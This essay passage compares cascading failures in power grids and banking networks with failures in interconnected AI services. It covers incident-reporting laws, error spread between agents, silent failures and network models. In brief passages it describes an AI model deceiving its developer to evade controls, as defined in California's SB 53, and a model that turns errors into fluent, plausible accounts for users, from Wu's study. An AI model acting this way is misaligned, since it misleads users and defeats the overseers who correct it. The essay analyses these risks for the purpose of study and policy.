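It is hard to tell how much the mandatory standards have helped. The Northeast hasn't had another blackout like the one in 2003, but such events are so rare that two decades without one is weak evidence that the standards work. In September 2011, with the standards in force, a cascade cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and northern Mexico.

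Each grid company sees only its own part of the grid, so regional operators monitor a wider area. In Europe, centres such as Coreso, which has 15 coordination tasks under EU law, check several countries' plans together. A wider view helps only if it includes the right data. MISO was working with outdated line data in 2003, and the European centres' checks gave no warning of the Iberian blackout. No organisation has even this partial view of AI services. Gateway operators can see traffic switch between providers, but not the data centres or suppliers those providers rely on.

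Europe also requires a public inquiry after a blackout. Under the procedure described in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), an expert panel investigates an incident at the top of an official scale. The panel's chairs must come from grid operators that the incident didn't directly affect. ENTSO-E set up the Iberian panel two weeks after the blackout, led by an Austrian and a Hungarian expert. It published the facts in October 2025 and its analysis of causes in March 2026.

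The panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies and had no authority to assign legal blame, but outsiders could still use its account. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, draws on it to argue that the root cause was institutional, partly because regulation had kept renewable plants from using voltage controls they already had.

### What AI companies have to report

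AI providers mostly investigate their own outages and decide what to publish. OpenAI explained its failure of 25 July 2026 in detail, while Anthropic never specified the infrastructure problem behind Claude's outage on 3 September. Detailed reports help other engineers, but no outside panel checks them, and a company can leave out a supplier's name.

New state laws require some incident reports, but not about ordinary outages. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

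- tampering with a model's weights, or gaining unauthorised access to them, with death or injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons assistance or a model evading control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

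A day-long failure of ChatGPT would not meet this definition, no matter how many businesses it stopped. An error cascade would count only if it fit one of the four descriptions, so a wrong claim that led a thousand companies to issue bad refunds would normally go unreported. The law doesn't cover cloud companies or gateways unless they develop such models themselves.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses much the same definition, so it leaves the same gap.

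American utilities, by contrast, must report large outages to the Department of Energy whatever the cause, for example when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour. Utilities also keep detailed records of smaller failures. Dobson and colleagues used such records to estimate how often one line outage leads to another. Neither state law will produce similar data for AI services.

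## Where the electrical analogy fails

Borrowing methods from grid engineers makes sense only where AI systems fail as grids do. Researchers who compare the two have mostly drawn general conclusions. Xing and Lin begin their discussion of cascades in agentic AI with power grids and networked devices, where one component's malfunction can set off changes in others. They infer that developers should map the dependencies between layers, monitor the layers together, and put redundancy and checkpoints between them. This advice does not use the equations of power flow, so it could be sound even if AI were quite unlike a grid.

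Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), list blackouts, flash crashes in financial markets and ecosystem collapses as failures that arise from connections. They expect AI networks to be larger than human ones because software is easy to copy, faster because software acts quickly, and denser because general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of partner. They conclude that testing each system on its own is not enough. The blackout research they cite includes the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, which covers the danger of links but not the benefit.

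Larger, faster and denser networks could well have more cascades, but this depends on what the links carry.

### Power divides, but errors multiply

When a power line carrying 600 megawatts trips, the remaining lines divide that flow. Two equal lines would each take on 300 megawatts, and ten would each take on 60. But an agent that sends a false statement to ten others sends each of them the whole statement. Extra links therefore reduce the added load on each power line but spread an error to more agents, which makes error cascades more likely in a densely connected AI system than experience with grids would suggest. A correction can also reach every agent in full, so dense links help once somebody has found the mistake and the recipients accept the correction.

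Text can also deteriorate as AI systems pass it along. Generators make up for the energy that power lines lose as heat, but a fact that drops out of a document is harder to replace. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and, after each rewrite, answer ten factual questions about the original article. Accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each step.

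GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a humorous version for teenagers may omit a fact without getting it wrong. By contrast, the agents that Jamshidi and colleagues tested reduced unsupported content from one step to the next, perhaps partly because they could all see the original question.

### Rules, queues and substitutes

In the example of three lines into a city, line B overloaded while line C had spare capacity, because impedance alone determined how the power divided. A gateway program, by contrast, can send excess requests to whichever AI provider has room. This makes overload cascades less likely if the gateway has current information on each provider's spare capacity.

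But rules can also change for the worse, and for many systems at once. Hammond and colleagues warn that one update by a model developer could accidentally connect or cut off a vast number of agents and applications. They add that AI systems may come to deal more with each other than with people, for reasons such as speed and cost, which could make some systems more central than anyone intended. A map of AI connections could be wrong within hours, whereas a map of the grid goes out of date slowly because new power lines take years to build. The freedom to reroute traffic therefore adds a risk as well as reducing one. In July 2026, for example, a routing change overloaded part of ChatGPT's capacity.

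Many AI tasks can also wait, but a grid has to match generation to load from moment to moment. Xing and Lin suggest running energy-heavy AI work when clean electricity is plentiful, which only works if some of it can be delayed. Suppose a service that can handle 100 requests a minute receives 140 a minute for half an hour and then 70. It builds up a queue of 1,200 requests and then clears it in 40 minutes without refusing any, whereas a grid with the same shortfall would have to cut off customers.

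The longest wait in that queue is 12 minutes, which would be acceptable for a batch of insurance claims but not for a chatbot. If programs time out after one minute and resend their requests, the queue helps sustain the overload. Queuing therefore makes cascades less likely for tasks with generous time limits, but can make them more likely for tasks with short ones.

Electricity from any power station will run the same motor, but AI models differ even in how they fail. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts rather than leave something out. An insurer's software might catch its usual model's mistakes by looking for empty fields. After failover to a model that fills every field with something plausible, that check would miss the new model's mistakes.

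Differences between models make wrong output more likely after a customer switches models, but they make overload cascades less likely. A customer who can't accept a substitute model loses service instead of adding to another provider's load. These differences would also prevent more common-cause failures if the errors of leading models were less closely correlated.

### Hidden and stored errors

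When a large generator trips, the frequency changes across the whole grid, but a wrong answer from an AI system may not affect anything that instruments measure. In the *MAESTRO* tests, about 75 per cent of failures gave no error signal and became apparent only when someone inspected the output.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a working agent system over eight weeks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures, while unit tests and health checks reported no problem during most incidents. In the type Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error into a fluent, plausible account for the user. Wu studied a single system, and the 70 per cent is a share of only the failures that somebody eventually noticed. Grid operators can miss trouble too, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, but a blackout is eventually obvious.

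When a service fails silently, giving wrong answers instead of stopping, it reduces the risk of overload but gives errors longer to spread. Customers keep sending it traffic, so no other service has to take on the load. If it visibly stopped, it would produce no more mistakes, but its traffic might overload a rival.

Restarting also fixes a grid more completely than it fixes an AI system. When Spain restored its supply in April 2025, the high voltage that had caused the blackout did not return. An AI system can restart in minutes and then read from its memory the same false entry that caused the failure. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which false information placed in one agent persisted through stored documents.

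Stored errors make a cascade more likely to recur, though not more likely to begin. If a company clears the memory of only four out of five agents, the fifth can pass the error to the others again. Software has one advantage, since a company can keep dated copies of its files. If it knows when the error entered, it can restore an earlier copy, though it will lose any correct work done since.

### Agents can refuse what they receive

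Physical laws determine how much current a power line carries until a relay disconnects it, but an agent can compare a message with a record, ask for evidence or reject the message. Even a mediocre check may stop a cascade. Suppose each agent that holds a false claim passes it to 1.5 others on average. If recipients reject the claim more than a third of the time, an average of fewer than one accepts it, and the claim dies out.

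That calculation assumes that every error has the same chance of rejection. Suppose instead that agents always recognise half of all errors and never the other half. They still reject 50 per cent on average, but an error they can't recognise still spreads from each agent to 1.5 others. Agents built on similar models are probably closer to this case, because they tend to have the same blind spots.

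Agents that can refuse may also fail to do so because they tend to go along with a majority. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this conformity as a separate failure mode. Checking makes error cascades less likely mainly when an agent can consult a source outside the conversation, such as a booking record.

### Is a shared network structure enough?

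Some conclusions from network theory hold for both grids and AI systems despite these differences, because they depend only on which components are linked and not on what the links carry. If every route between two systems passes through one component, losing that component separates them. If there is no route, a failure can't spread from one system to the other, although a common cause can still disable both. A company can therefore find a single point of failure from a map of its connections alone.

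Korkali and colleagues tested what else a network's structure can predict. They compared five networks of the same size, including the Polish grid, a square lattice and a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links. In a simple contagion model, a node failed when the share of its neighbours that had failed passed a randomly chosen threshold. A more realistic model calculated how power would reroute. Both models ranked the networks' vulnerability to random failures in nearly the same order, with the grid and the lattice most vulnerable and the scale-free network least.

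That ranking offers little reassurance about AI. Random failures seldom hit a hub because hubs are few, but in AI the hubs are a handful of providers whose models serve many applications and who have frequent outages.

A network's structure was a poor guide to how it would fail. As the initial damage increased, the contagion model went abruptly from survival to collapse, while the power-flow model changed more gradually. Structure was also not enough to decide whether to couple a grid to a communication network, because the answer depended on what the links did.

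Structural measures also failed to identify the most dangerous nodes. Hines and colleagues found that one measure picked out the nodes on the greatest number of shortest routes, and another picked out the nodes with the most links. In simulated blackouts, however, the most dangerous nodes were those that carried the most power. Removing ten of these cut off 72 per cent of load on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least power.

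Even for a grid, a map of the wires may not show how components affect one another during a cascade. The 2019 survey *Interaction Graphs for Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grids* gives this as a reason to graph those effects instead. An AI company would need similar information, because a list of suppliers can show that two services share a gateway but not what either would do if the gateway became slow.

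### A model for each link

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that systemic risks depend on their domain. It suggests that financial collapse probably has a unique pattern of interaction, while pandemics and computer viruses may share one. The links between AI deployments also differ enough to need separate models.

| Link | Suitable model | What to measure |
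|---|---|---|
| Traffic that moves between providers | Grid overload, with queues and retries added | Spare capacity at peak load, the share of traffic that moves, and how often programs retry |
| Shared facilities | Common-cause reliability | Which services need each facility, and how often it fails |
| Similar models | Common-cause reliability | How often the models fail on the same cases |
| Outputs used as inputs | Epidemic spread | Which agents read which outputs, and how often they accept or drop an error |

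The overload model suits traffic because every service has limited capacity and requests, like power, shift to other routes when a service fails. Routing rules, rather than impedance, determine which routes the requests take.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve system economists writing in their own names, arrive at the common-cause model from banking. They treat a shared AI model as an exposure that a company can't reduce by running more agents. They also adapt a formula that banks use for loans to calculate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its reach. They warn against multiplying the averages of the three, because one event can raise them all.

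Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 per cent of tasks, and each mistake affects 10 customers. On one day in 100, a faulty update raises these figures to 20 per cent and 500 customers. The average mistake rate is then about 1.2 per cent and the average reach about 15 customers. Multiplying these averages gives 0.18 customers harmed per task. The true average is 1.1, about six times as high, because over 90 per cent of the harm occurs on the bad days. Nagaraj and Lee's figures are also illustrative, so their work supports the form of the model but not any estimate of the danger.

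Epidemic models suit errors because an agent that passes on an error still has it. But a virus is roughly as infectious in one town as in the next, while the rate at which agents pass on errors seems to depend on how they are connected. When Xie and colleagues spread a codeword among agents, the fitted passing rate was 0.37 where every agent read every other, 0.67 in a star and 0.92 in a chain. Perhaps an agent with only one source relies on it more heavily. Whatever the reason, a company can't measure the rate in one arrangement and assume it will hold in another.

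Some failures fall between these models. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that agents that defer to one another more under stress can all go wrong together, even if they use different AI models. Replacing some of the AI models would not prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee have no data on how often it happens.

A single incident can also involve several links in turn. A damaged power line might stop a data centre, and its customers' traffic might then overload a backup provider. A gateway might then switch to a weaker model that writes a false summary of a claim, which an agent saves. Engineers could repair the power line the same day, but the false summary could still be in the files a year later.

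### Banks as a rival comparison

Lending between banks may be a better comparison than electricity for some of these links. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that borrow from one another. Each bank must pay its outside creditors, such as depositors and employees, before it repays the banks that lent to it. If it can't repay those banks in full, they share the loss and may fail in turn.

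Suppose five banks each have 10 million dollars to spare after all payments, and one of them suffers a loss. If the loans between the banks are large enough, the total number of failures is as follows.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of 35 million | Loss of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank borrows equally from all the others | 1 | 5 |
| Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | 3 | 5 |
| Separate groups of two and three, with the loss in the smaller group | 2 | 2 |

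When one bank loses 35 million, it covers 10 million itself. If it has four lenders, each loses 6.25 million and survives. In the ring, its only lender loses the whole 25 million and fails, and the next lender fails too. A loss of 60 million exceeds the 50 million that all five banks can absorb together, so dense links bring down every bank. If the banks are split into separate groups, three survive, because the outside creditors of the two failed banks bear the rest of the loss.

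Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result that densely linked banking networks are safest when the loss is smaller than the combined spare money of all the banks. When the loss is larger, dense networks are among the most dangerous, and networks with only weak ties between groups do better.

Traffic between AI providers behaves similarly. In the earlier example of three services, the two remaining services had spare capacity for only 60 of the 70 requests a minute that the failed one could no longer answer. With five such services, the remaining four would have spare capacity for 120. Refusing requests is like letting outside creditors bear a loss, since some users go without so that the other services keep working.

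Failover agreements also resemble loans in that the parties choose them. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) found that banks consider how their lending affects their immediate creditors but ignore its effect on the rest of the network. A company choosing a backup provider likewise has little reason to ask how many other companies have chosen the same one.

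The banking model is further evidence that a network's structure alone doesn't determine its stability. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a ring is as stable as any other evenly balanced network when effects between firms are proportional, as in some models of trade between industries. But when firms are linked by debt, the ring is the most fragile of these networks for small losses.

Research on actual lending gives the theory only partial support. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes a similar theoretical result, in which no links are best if large shocks are likely and full connection is best if shocks are mostly small. But *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) found that the total risk in an interbank market was usually about what the banks' balance sheets would predict, so the pattern of links added little. *The systemic impact of edges in financial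 networks* (2025) studied a sparse network of banks and firms and found that adding a link usually raised the risk, even for small shocks.

This last result conflicts with the theory less than it seems. A new loan probably increased total lending, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues hold each bank's total fixed and change only how it is spread. They prove separately that more lending makes any such network more fragile.

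The banking model describes the spread of errors no better than the electrical model does, because four readers of a false claim each receive the whole claim, while four lenders can split a loss of 25 million among themselves.

Banks hold capital, which can absorb a loss from any source, much as a spare power station can replace any other. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have nothing equivalent. Extra human review can't replace a way to undo mistakes, and neither can recover private data that an agent has already sent out. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action, which is true when an agent acts on its own. But if a person has to approve each payment before it leaves the account, review is a form of prevention.
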